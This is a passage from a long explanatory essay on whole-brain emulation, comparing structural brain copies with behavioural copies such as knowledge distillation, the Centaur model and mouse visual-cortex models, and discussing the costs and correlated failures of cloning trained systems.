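New learning is hard to test because the scan kills the original animal, so its later behaviour can't be compared with the emulation's. Researchers could scan some of a group of genetically similar animals raised the same way, then give the emulations and the surviving animals the same new task. They would compare how quickly each group learned, how much it forgot, and how it coped when the task changed. The emulations' results should fall within the range of the living animals' results. A version of each emulation that is frozen, so that it can't make lasting changes, should fail. If it passed, the task would not require such changes.

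A shorter check could use a single animal. Researchers would image some of its synapses without killing it, run a model of that patch of tissue, and compare the predicted changes with later images. They could not expect a match at every synapse, because Tan and colleagues found that the number of receptors in individual spines shifts considerably even without special treatment. The model would have to predict the overall pattern, such as how many synapses survive and which kinds grow stronger.

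Testing how synapses strengthen would take only an hour or two, but testing how they grow and disappear would take at least several weeks, including periods of sleep. In the example of drift above, a one-minute test would have missed an error that doubled the average synapse by the end of the day. A slower error might take months to show. A fast computer could simulate those months in less time, but the living animals used for comparison would still have to live through them. For an emulation meant to continue a human life, a few weeks without visible errors would therefore be weak evidence that it would still work properly in its tenth year.

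## Copying behaviour instead of structure

An emulation has to reproduce a brain's wiring, parameters and update rules accurately. Researchers can instead record what a brain or a person does and train a machine to do the same, without asking how the original does it. This is a third option, between copying a brain and training a machine from scratch. Such a machine may simulate the original, but it does not emulate it, because nothing makes its internal causes match the original's.

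### What a student learns from a teacher's wrong answers

Engineers already copy behaviour from one machine to another by distillation, which trains a "student" system to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed it into the method usually used today. Hinton and his colleagues observed that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a differently built network could have the same knowledge. They preferred to think of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

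Suppose the teacher recognises handwritten digits. It computes a score z for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. To distil the teacher, a programmer runs it on a set of images at a high temperature and saves the probabilities. The student then processes the same images, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives in this form:

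L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p_s) + α · T² · KL(p_t^(T) || p_s^(T))

The first term measures how far the student's ordinary probabilities p_s are from the correct answer y. The second measures how far its probabilities at temperature T are from the teacher's at the same temperature. The number α sets the balance between them, and the factor T² makes up for the second term's weaker effect on the weights when T is high. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

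Hinton and colleagues give the example of two images of a 2. To the teacher, the first has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and for the second image these chances are reversed. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only possible answers, a temperature of 20 would turn those chances into the following percentages:

| | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, both images | 100 | 0 | 0 |
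| Teacher, first image | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Teacher, second image | 54 | 19 | 27 |

Suppose a student is sure both images are 2s but finds 3 and 7 equally unlikely, so that at the same temperature its probabilities are 54, 23 and 23 per cent. Training on the correct answer alone would barely change its scores for 3 and 7, because the slope of the first term with respect to those scores is only about 0.00000004. The slope of the second term, including T², is about 0.8. The second term raises the score for 3 and lowers the score for 7 on the first image, and does the opposite on the second. The student therefore learns which 2s look like 3s, information that the correct answer doesn't contain.

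On the standard test of 10,000 digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network, the student, made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 images of 3 in the test, but only 14 after they raised a setting for how readily it answered "3". They chose that setting using the test itself, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Still, the student had learned to recognise 3s without seeing any in training, by using the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

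### Brain recordings as a training signal

A person who looks at a picture of a 2 says "two" without giving a list of probabilities. Brain recordings might supply some of the missing information. *WBE and DRL*, an essay by the writer Gwern, proposes using them this way and credits the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0. The essay calls the choice between training from scratch and copying nearly every neuron a false dichotomy.

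In one version, researchers show the same images to many people and record their brain activity. They then train a network to produce matching activity, taking one person's recordings at a time. This can be written as an extra term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ · D(a, b)

L_task is the network's error on its ordinary task, D measures the difference between the network's activity a and the person's activity b, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Some forms of distillation similarly match the teacher's internal layers as well as its outputs. Eye tracking could provide a simpler signal. If a network learning to drive had a record of where human drivers looked, it would not have to discover which parts of the road matter.

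Gwern wants to capture what all the brains have in common, so the method could at most produce a generic mind. He also admits that such methods may not give the best results on any task, since it is usually simpler to use far more ordinary data. That has been true so far, as language models became highly capable with almost no brain recordings.

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, makes a much stronger claim. A model trained only on an animal's neural activity and behaviour could, on this theory, become functionally indistinguishable from the animal, and might even be conscious. Mitelut calls such models "emulators", although they are not emulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because they don't have to reproduce the brain's components. In simplified form, an emulator consists of two learned functions:

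w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1))

behaviour(t) = E(w(t))

Here w is the activity at the recording sites, each of which may cover many neurons, and s is the sensory input. R predicts the next activity and E predicts what the animal does.

The theory rests on the conjecture that the effects of neural activity don't depend on what caused it. If two neurons were cut off from their usual inputs and a device delivered exactly the spikes those inputs would have sent, the neurons would fire as before and affect everything they connect to in the same way. Mitelut also points to surgery on awake patients, in which electrical stimulation of the brain can produce emotions, images or a desire to act.

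The conjecture is plausible, and like premise 1 of the shortcut claim, it treats the present condition as what matters. But it assumes that the device already delivers the right spikes. A model trained on recordings has to produce the right spikes in situations that the recordings don't include, and the conjecture gives no reason to think it can. Evidence from surgical stimulation doesn't help much, because the electrode supplies only a crude stimulus and a living brain produces the rest of the response.

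Mitelut argues that laboratories could collect enough data. Fifteen rodents with 128 recording sites each, sampled 1,000 times a second for two years, would yield about 120 trillion measurements, roughly the estimated size of the training data for the language model GPT-4. This comparison overstates how much information the recordings would contain, because measurements a millisecond apart are often nearly the same. A mouse also has about 70 million neurons, according to the Allen Institute, so each site would have to represent more than half a million of them. Mitelut leaves the question of whether such emulators would work to experiments.

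### A model of the mouse visual cortex

The most detailed test so far used single neurons in the visual cortex of mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) showed mice videos while imaging the activity of excitatory neurons in this area. They trained a network on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice.

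The network has four parts. One computes what the mouse sees from its eye position, and another tracks its running and pupil size. A large "core" turns this information into features of the scene, and a "readout" calculates each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video. For comparison, they trained complete models on data from each new mouse alone.

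They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, adjusted for the neurons' own variability so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the median score across neurons was above 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of training video, whereas the models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for kinds of image absent from the training, such as moving stripes and flashing dots. For the stripes, 16 minutes of ordinary video was enough to score above 0.55.

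This is good evidence that a copy of behaviour can work beyond the cases in its record. The model's weights also contained information about structure, although its training had included no anatomy. A simple classifier used the 512 weights in each neuron's readout to identify which of 11 anatomical types the neuron belonged to, with 32 per cent accuracy compared with 9 per cent by chance.

The match is far from complete, since a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42 per cent of the variation that a perfect model could predict. Wang and colleagues note that they modelled only parts of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching a screen. The design also limits which experiments the model can replace. Its simulated neurons don't send signals to one another, since each gets its activity directly from the core. Silencing one would therefore change nothing in the others, while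 in a mouse it could affect every neuron downstream. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* uses a different design, fitting two-layer networks to the responses of mouse and monkey neurons to still images.

### Centaur and ten million human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to whole people, using no brain data for training. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants. In many of these experiments, people chose repeatedly between options and learned from the rewards. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far in the experiment. They called the result Centaur. They kept Llama's own weights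 fixed and trained only about 100 million added weights, 0.15 per cent of the number in Llama.

The measure was the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. For participants left out of its training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science and 0.58 for Llama. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

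Centaur also did well when the experiment changed. In one familiar task, people choose spaceships that travel to planets with treasure. When a new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model. On logic problems, which were not in its training experiments, it scored 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama.

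Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur was following the experiments at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with one to always output J. Centaur's predictions became less accurate, but were still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed those models on two. They concluded that it relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's creators did not answer the site's questions about these findings before the article was published.

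The test with only the choices is the stronger of these results. If a model given only a list of key presses can still outperform a specialised model, then outperforming the specialised model is weak evidence of having captured how people think. The instruction to output J is harder to interpret. The text that followed still described people who had not obeyed it, so a model trained to predict those people should ignore the instruction.

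Other critics found that Centaur can behave unlike any person. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. The testers could also make it give reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even successful prediction would not explain human thought. Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

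The complaint about explanation matters to psychologists, but someone who only wants a machine with human abilities can ignore it. That person wouldn't mind a machine that recalls 256 digits either. But if the goal is to copy human behaviour, recalling that many digits is clearly a failure, and a test on ordinary choices would not have revealed it.

Centaur may be useful despite these faults. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and developed theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used, and report that such theories can generalise to people.

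### Language models as copies of human output

Before any training on the experiments, Llama scored almost as well as the specialised models, although it had mostly learned to predict text. Text evidently contains a lot of information about how people choose.

Language models belong with the other copies of behaviour because they learn from what human intelligence has produced. A text shows only the word its author chose, like a teacher that gives only single answers. But many authors write similar passages, and the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 70 out of 100 writers continue a passage with one word and 30 with another, the average loss is

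−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p, the probability given to the first word, is 0.7. With enough text, training can therefore recover something like the full probabilities of a teacher made up of everyone who wrote the text.

This route also avoids repeating the history of human intelligence. Mathematicians took centuries to develop calculus, but a model can learn it from textbooks. People can too, but only after evolution and childhood have prepared their brains for reading, and the model skips both. Its developers start from a result that others have already worked out, like someone who copies row 1,000 of a Rule 110 pattern without computing the earlier rows.

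However, a language model is trained on the textbook without access to its author's brain. Training has to find some other mechanism that produces similar text, and, as with the model trained on a diary, the text leaves out much of what people think. Many current models also do more than copy human output, because developers train them further by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

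### Different mechanisms behind the same record

A machine can match a person's behaviour in every recorded case and still behave differently in the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which a person chooses repeatedly between two options. For the first 50 trials, option 1 pays off 80 per cent of the time and option 2 pays off 20 per cent of the time, and then the odds reverse without warning.

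Suppose someone chooses option 1 for 55 trials, notices that the odds have reversed, and chooses option 2 for the other 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, even though it ignores rewards. If the model makes its own choices, repeating its last one with a probability of 98/99, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of switching in the ten trials after the odds reverse. The prediction test doesn't detect this failure because the model receives the person's real choices at every step, including the switch.

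Namazova and colleagues found a similar weakness in Centaur. In the reversal task, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but it adapted less well than Llama when it had to make all the choices itself. In some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict in this task came from a simple learning model, not from people. In a second task, which does use human data, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and earned a similar average score (54.1, against 52.8 for people). The two groups used different measures, and their disagreement is unresolved. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people.

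A broader record helps because it rules out more of the wrong mechanisms. When Hinton and colleagues trained a student network only on 7s and 8s, it got 47 per cent of all digits wrong. Adjusting its bias towards answering "7" or "8" reduced that to 13 per cent. It had therefore learned a surprising amount from a narrow record, but it still did far worse than a student trained on every digit except 3. A record of a human life will always be narrow in places, because it can't include, for example, how the person would respond to a bereavement that hasn't happened.

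Some differences don't appear in behaviour, however long it is recorded. The two neurons with swapped time constants, discussed earlier, gave exactly the same output for every input. The swap would do no harm until a drug or an injury affected only one of the neurons.

### Structural copies need behavioural tests too

Advocates of emulation can fairly argue that a copy with the right parts and rules will respond correctly even to events that no one has recorded, because the same causes are at work. But its builders can't tell by inspection whether the parts and rules are right. In the worm model BAAIWorm, the anatomy looked right before the network behaved realistically.

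Mitelut similarly points out that there is no predetermined limit on how much drift from the original is acceptable, even for a perfect mechanistic model. Researchers must therefore choose tests and thresholds for a structural copy, just as they would for a trained predictor.

However, the same test result is stronger evidence for Shiu and colleagues' fly model than for Centaur. Shiu and colleagues fitted a single parameter, so the wiring must account for much of their model's success. Centaur has about 100 million fitted parameters, so it could more easily match people's choices through the wrong mechanism. Connectome models with trained parameters, such as the fly vision model, fall in between.

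The two kinds of copy could also be used together. A scan destroys the brain, so no one can later test how it would have responded to a new image. Wang and colleagues partly solved this problem for the mouse in the MICrONS project by fitting a model to recordings made while it was alive, before its cortex was sliced for electron microscopy. Researchers can still run new visual experiments on the model, and if they built an emulation from the slices, they could compare its responses with the model's. Because the model's median scores for that mouse were between 0.58 and 0.76, though, a disagreement might well come from an error in the model rather than in the emulation.

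## Cloning a trained system

The owner of a digital network can duplicate it without distillation by copying the file that stores its weights. The copy can do what the original could as soon as it is running. A developer could therefore spend as much as needed to bring one system to a "gold standard" of skill, then copy it as many times as there is work for it. This plan could apply to a learned system or to an emulated person.

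### One pupil, many workers

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people, programming steadily for fifty years, might produce a machine that could pass for an adult in conversation, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program could be simple. Zador's work on innate abilities suggests that a good deal is already in place at birth. As a first approximation, Turing assumed that the education would take as much work as a human child's. He didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's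 judgment in place of natural selection.

Turing's machine repeats development instead of skipping it. If someone can copy the educated machine, though, only one pupil has to finish school.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy in which an employer trains one emulation for a job and copies it a million times. He gave Gizmodo the example of a billion good lawyers, all copied from the human best suited to the work. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson predicted that most emulations would descend from the few hundred most productive people in that economy.

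*Everything and More* agrees that a large supply of human-level minds would be enormously valuable, but doubts that a copied connectome would have the motives a worker needs. Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that employers could select, train, instruct and monitor emulations exactly as they would the original person, and that they have never needed to know whether an employee's motives are real. This is a good answer for a successful emulation, which Hanson defines as one that behaves like its source. But as a commenter pointed out, the article also raised concerns about a copy that behaves differently, such as a listless copy of an energetic person. Employers would therefore have to test the emulation itself rather than rely on the donor's record.

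A critic in Econlib (2016) asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life. If they did, the critic argues, most of Hanson's detailed picture of the emulations' society would be wrong. The objection doesn't affect the technical idea, but it shows that the "gold standard" depends on what the person choosing wants, and an employer may want obedience as much as skill.

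### What has to go into the copy

Digital copies are exact because computers correct small disturbances each time they read a bit. Suppose a memory cell stores a 1 as 1.0 volt and a 0 as no voltage, and the circuit reads anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. If the voltage sags to 0.8, the circuit still reads a 1 and writes a full 1.0 volt into the copy. A thousandth-generation copy is therefore as accurate as the first, and a program can check that every bit matches. A network with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in about 27 minutes.

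The receiving machine must also process the bits in the same way as the original. Kleiner (2024) explains in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that each type of processor offers a fixed list of basic operations, called its instruction set architecture. Programmers build software from these operations, and manufacturers can change the underlying circuits without affecting what the software does.

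Even so, the same weights can behave differently on two machines. One possible cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and different chips or settings may add the numbers in a different order. The difference is usually harmless, but when a language model scores two candidates for the next word almost equally, it can change which word the model picks. Every later word is then based on different text. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so repeating their output exactly requires copying the source of the random numbers too.

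Larger differences come from the software and data used with the weights. The copy needs the same software for dividing text into the units the network learned from, or its output will be nonsense. It also needs the instructions the operator places before the user's question, any notes the system has saved from earlier work, and its tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. If an assistant relies on its notes, copying only the weights preserves its general ability but not its knowledge of current tasks. A copy of an emulated lawyer would similarly need her case files, a simulated body, and the current state of her brain.

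### Weights that fit one device

All this depends on hardware whose physical quirks don't affect the computation. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considered doing without such hardware in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). In the passages that Kleiner quotes, he describes learning that exploits unknown variations in a particular device. The resulting parameters suit only that device, and he calls the computation "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is "immortal" in that its knowledge can move to another machine.

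In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) writes that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to keep their copies identical. Analogue devices, which compute directly with quantities such as currents, can use very little power if the learning process takes advantage of their quirks. But a second device can then acquire the knowledge only by imitating the first one's outputs, as in distillation, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". *Mortal Computation* (2023) applies the same idea to living things and suggests that generally intelligent machines may need mortal computation, partly for its advantages in a world with a changing climate.

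A trained weight can work badly when copied to another device, because training fits it to the first device's flaws. Suppose a device with one adjustable weight should pass on its input unchanged, but a manufacturing flaw makes it multiply everything by 0.8. Training sets the weight to 1.25, which corrects the flaw exactly, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A second device has a flaw that multiplies everything by 1.1. With the copied weight, its output is 37.5 per cent too high, since 1.1 × 1.25 = 1.375. A weight of 1, which would be correct for a device with no flaw, would have given an error of only 10 per cent.

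Thompson's evolved circuit worked less well on another part of the same chip, and researchers have since measured larger losses when moving trained networks from software to analogue chips. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) trained a network in software to distinguish five handwritten digits. They then converted it to 3,700 synapses on BrainScaleS, a system that imitates spiking neurons with analogue circuits on a silicon wafer. Even after calibration, the time constants of the neuron circuits typically varied by 10 per cent, and accuracy fell from 97 to 72 per cent. The researchers then recorded the circuits' activity, used the recordings to adjust the weights, and repeated this a few dozen times, which raised accuracy to 95 per cent.

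Weis, Spilger and colleagues repeated the exercise on a newer chip in *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020), with smaller losses. They also deliberately removed the calibration, so that synapses with the same setting differed in strength by up to a factor of four. One pass through the training images on this uncalibrated chip raised the smaller network's accuracy to 96.1 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent on the calibrated chip.

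In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) simulated a circuit of about 600 transistors that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. When the transistors differed by the 1.3 millivolts (mV) expected of that design, weights copied from software lost no accuracy. Median accuracy was 86.7 per cent at 3 mV and 76.7 per cent at 5 mV. Retraining the four worst copies on their own circuits restored their accuracy. The test contained only 30 flowers, so one misidentified flower changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

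| Network | Accuracy in software (%) | Copied to the circuit (%) | After retraining there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues, five digits | 97 | 72 | 95 |
| Weis and colleagues, ten digits, larger network | 98.1 | 92.1 | 98.0 |
| Weis and colleagues, ten digits, smaller network | 97.4 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| Jin and Chaffey, irises, four worst simulated circuits | 90 | 53–63 | 88–96 |

A little retraining reverses these losses, since most of the knowledge survives the move. But each device needs its own retraining, and its effects may not last. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) warns that the weights on an analogue chip may drift after tuning. In an optical network that Xu's group had studied earlier, a temperature change of 0.2 °C reduced accuracy at reading digits from 99 to 67 per cent.

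### Training for devices that don't exist yet

Mortality results partly from how people train the device. In the one-weight example, an engineer who wanted a single setting for both devices would choose about 1.03. The first device's output would then be 18 per cent too low and the second's 13 per cent too high, but both errors would be smaller than the 37.5 per cent error.

*Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) does this on a larger scale, averaging the error over K differently flawed devices at every training step:

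L(θ) = (1/K) · Σ_k L(θ; ξ_k)

Here θ is the shared setting and ξ_k is the flaws of device k. Training on one device reduced the relative error on that device to about one part in a million, but the resulting settings transferred unreliably to other devices. Training on 16 sampled devices at once gave the lowest average error on unseen devices at every level of variation tested.

In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024), Xu, Luo and colleagues add a penalty for settings where a small change in θ would greatly increase the error. They report that the trained settings can move between devices of the same design without losing accuracy. In their simulations, as in the one-weight example, settings from ordinary training on one device transferred even less well than those from software. Chips made of memristors, components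 whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, show a similar pattern. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), ordinary software-trained networks lost significant accuracy on a new chip, but networks trained to allow for the hardware lost less than 2 per cent.

Some of what a device learns may transfer even when its weights don't. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) transferred learning settings, such as the learning rate, between three chips. All nine combinations of chip and settings worked, but each chip still had to learn its game from the beginning. People seem to be similar if they share most of their update rules, since each person still has to learn a language such as French individually.

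### A brain is the analogue case

Brains are a more extreme case than any of these chips, because two chips of one design have matching parts, whereas most neurons in one person's cortex have no exact counterpart in another's. A person's synapses also developed together with the cells they connect, so their strengths suit those particular cells. In the lobster simulations, five circuits with identical synapses produced five different rhythms because their cells differed. Nobody could transfer a lawyer's training by copying the lawyer's synapses into a student's brain, so the student has to be taught.

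A digital emulation would change this by recording the device's quirks as data. In the one-weight example, someone who copies only the 1.25 gets the wrong answer, but someone who also measures the 0.8 can multiply the two on any computer and get 1. For a brain, this means recording each cell's thresholds and time constants as well as its synaptic strengths, which is the difficulty that premises 2 and 3 of the shortcut claim describe. Once the file exists, it is as easy to copy as any other. All the loss occurs in going from brain to file, and every copy of the file has the same errors.

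The brain's continuous quantities don't prevent a digital machine from imitating it. Turing considered the objection that such imitation is impossible because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He answered with the example of the differential analyser, a mechanical computer that works with continuous quantities. A digital machine couldn't predict the exact value the analyser would give for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an observer would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation is similar.

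Kleiner says a mortal computation could be either an ordinary computation that nobody outside the device fully knows or one that does something no conventional computer program does. Enough measurement would make the first kind copyable. He argues that consciousness must be mortal in either sense, because some conscious animals presumably can't run programs, and he assumes that anything able to carry out a program's computation must be able to carry out the basic operations in it. The same reasoning would apply to a worm turning towards food, since a worm can't run programs either, yet programs can steer a simulated worm towards food. He allows that an immortal computation might still realise a mortal one. His argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that an emulation could have a brain's abilities, which is all that premise 4 requires.

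Running a trained system on brain-like hardware could make it harder to copy than a file. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* suggests that analogue computers with memristors could duplicate some neural structures rather than simulate them. If the essay is right, these computers would have a better claim to be duplicates than digital simulations do, but they would be harder to clone because each new one would need its own tuning.

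### What each copy costs

If training costs T and each copy costs a further r to make and install, then n copies cost, on average,

T/n + r

With T at $100 million and r at $1,000, a single copy costs $100,001,000. The average cost per copy falls to $101,000 for 1,000 copies and to $2,000 for 100,000 copies, half of it for training. Making more copies saves little more per copy, since the average is still $1,010 at ten million. The full $100 million must be spent however many copies are made, so 100,000 copies cost $200 million in total, and someone who needs only one expert saves nothing through copying.

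Nearly all the cost of educating human lawyers belongs in r, because each of them has to go to law school. Cloning moves that cost into T. An emulation's T would include the scan and the research behind it, though the donor's parents and teachers would already have provided the upbringing. Analogue hardware moves some of the cost back into r. If every chip needs $500 of individual tuning, the average cost can't fall below $1,500, however many copies are made.

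That part of the cost can be small if the chips share most of their flaws. *LCAP* (2026) tested one trained network on 30 optical chips that weren't used to tune it. Copied directly, the network averaged 80.4 per cent accuracy, with 60.2 per cent on the worst chip. One correction shared by all 30 chips raised the average to 92.7 per cent and the worst result to 89.2 per cent. A further correction for each chip, based on its responses to 32 test inputs, raised the average by only 0.7 points, to 93.4 per cent. The developer makes the shared correction once, so it belongs in T, and only the corrections for individual chips add to r.

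### The best score and the best candidate

Turing's experimenter has to train several machines and compare them to find a gold standard. If a hundred candidates cost $100 million each, T becomes $10 billion, and each of 100,000 copies now costs $101,000. The candidate with the best score is also probably not as good as its score.

Suppose each score s is the sum of true ability a and luck e, both normally distributed and equally spread. Measure everything in standard deviations of ability, with the average candidate at zero. The scores then have a spread of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. The winner's expected ability is

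E(a | s) = s · Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e)) = s/2

which is about 1.8. The winner is very good, but half of its lead was luck, and on a new test it will probably score about 1.8. The candidate with the greatest true ability stands at about 2.5 and may well have come second or tenth.

Cloning makes errors in estimating ability more serious. Given the winner's score of 3.5, the estimate of their true ability is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.7. When an employer hires many different people with high scores, some turn out better than expected and others worse, and the differences largely cancel. But if an employer makes 100,000 clones of the winner and the estimate was 0.7 too high, all 100,000 have an ability of 1.1, and making more clones doesn't reduce the error.

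Testing each candidate more helps more than training extra candidates. If every candidate takes four independent tests of the same kind, averaging the scores cuts the variance due to luck to a quarter, and the winner's expected ability rises from 1.8 to 2.2. With single tests, the same improvement would take about 800 candidates instead of 100, and the extra 700 would cost $70 billion to train. Hanson told Gizmodo that the typical emulation would be as capable as the very best humans. That is more plausible if employers choose donors on the evidence of a long career and then test the emulations thoroughly, but even a long career doesn't completely remove luck. Repeating the tests also won't reveal a weakness that they don't cover.

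### Five clones with the same blind spot

A hospital might ask five systems to read the same scan and raise the alarm if any of them sees a tumour. Suppose each misses 1 per cent of tumours. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same tumour with a probability of

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or once in ten billion. If the five are clones and the misses come from something in their shared weights, they will all miss the same 1 per cent, and the hospital gains nothing from the other four. A majority vote has the same weakness. At least three of five independent systems would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, but the clones would be wrong once in 100.

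How often clones make the same mistakes depends on why they make them. An error rate of 1 per cent could mean that the system always misses certain tumours, or that it has a 1 per cent chance of missing any given tumour because some of its choices are random. In the second case, five clones with different random numbers are as good as five independent systems. Running one system repeatedly on the cases it got wrong will show which kind of error it makes.

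Systems bought from five companies may not fail independently, because they may have trained on the same data. If each system misses one tumour in 100, and one in ten of those misses has a cause that affects all five, they will all miss the same tumour in about one case in 1,000. That is ten million times as often as if their errors were independent, but a tenth as often as five clones that all make the same errors.

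The advantage of shared faults is that one repair can fix them all. In *LCAP*, the shared correction improved all 30 chips. A company that discovers why its cloned lawyer misreads a certain contract can correct every copy overnight, whereas human lawyers would need a training course. But someone who discovers the fault first can exploit it in every copy.

### Clones that keep learning

Clones with fixed weights differ only in their notes, instructions and current inputs. If they keep learning, their weights diverge too. If each clone's experience randomly moves a certain weight up or down by 0.001 at every step, after 10,000 steps the weight will typically be 0.1 from its starting value and about 0.14 from the same weight in another clone. Lessons that all the clones receive move their weights together, so the clones diverge only because of differences in their experience.

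As copies accumulate different experiences, they regain some of the independence that cloning removed, but tests on the original gradually stop applying to them. A thousand copies of one lawyer, all made on the same morning, would still share a childhood after ten years, but each would have been shaped by different clients.

Digital networks offer a way to keep the clones together. Hinton points out that thousands of identical copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. If n copies start from the same weights w and each computes its own gradient g_i, the average after one step is

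w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)/n

which is exactly the step that one network would take after studying all n sets of data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

The method is less reliable if the clones learn separately for a long time before averaging. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in succession, and the product of the weights should be 1. One clone learns the weights 2 and 0.5, and another learns 0.5 and 2, so both are correct. Averaging the clones makes each weight 1.25, and the product becomes 1.56. Averaging the conductances of single-spike crab neurons failed for the same reason.

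Emulations would probably be harder to merge than artificial networks. Experience adds and removes synapses as well as changing their strength, so after a few months each copy would have connections that the other lacks, and averaging the two might leave those connections at half strength. Emulations would therefore have the first advantage that Hinton attributes to digital minds, exact copying, but might not have the second, combining what different copies learn. An employer could pass on what one copy had learned by replacing the others with new copies of it, but whatever the others had learned would be lost.

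An error in the update rules, such as the 5 per cent error that doubled the average strength of a synapse in 14 hours, would push every clone in the same direction, whatever each had experienced, so comparing the clones with one another might not reveal it. Restoring the saved original every morning would keep the error small, but the lawyers would lose their memories of the clients they had seen the day before.

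## Cost and timing of the two routes

Cloning saves money only after somebody has produced the first working system. For an emulation, that means scanning a human brain, finding the rules it follows and building computers that can run the result. According to the shortcut claim, copying a brain saves the twenty or more years a person takes to grow up and learn a profession. Whether copying is quicker depends on how long the scanning, research and computer building take, and on how far trained machines advance in the meantime.

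### The bill for one human brain

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues collected estimates for most stages of whole-brain emulation. The sceptic who expects a flawed emulation to drift from the original's personality used their report, and partly a language model, to produce a more detailed cost estimate in 2026. Nobody has tried any of these stages at human scale. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to trace every neuron are about a cubic millimetre.

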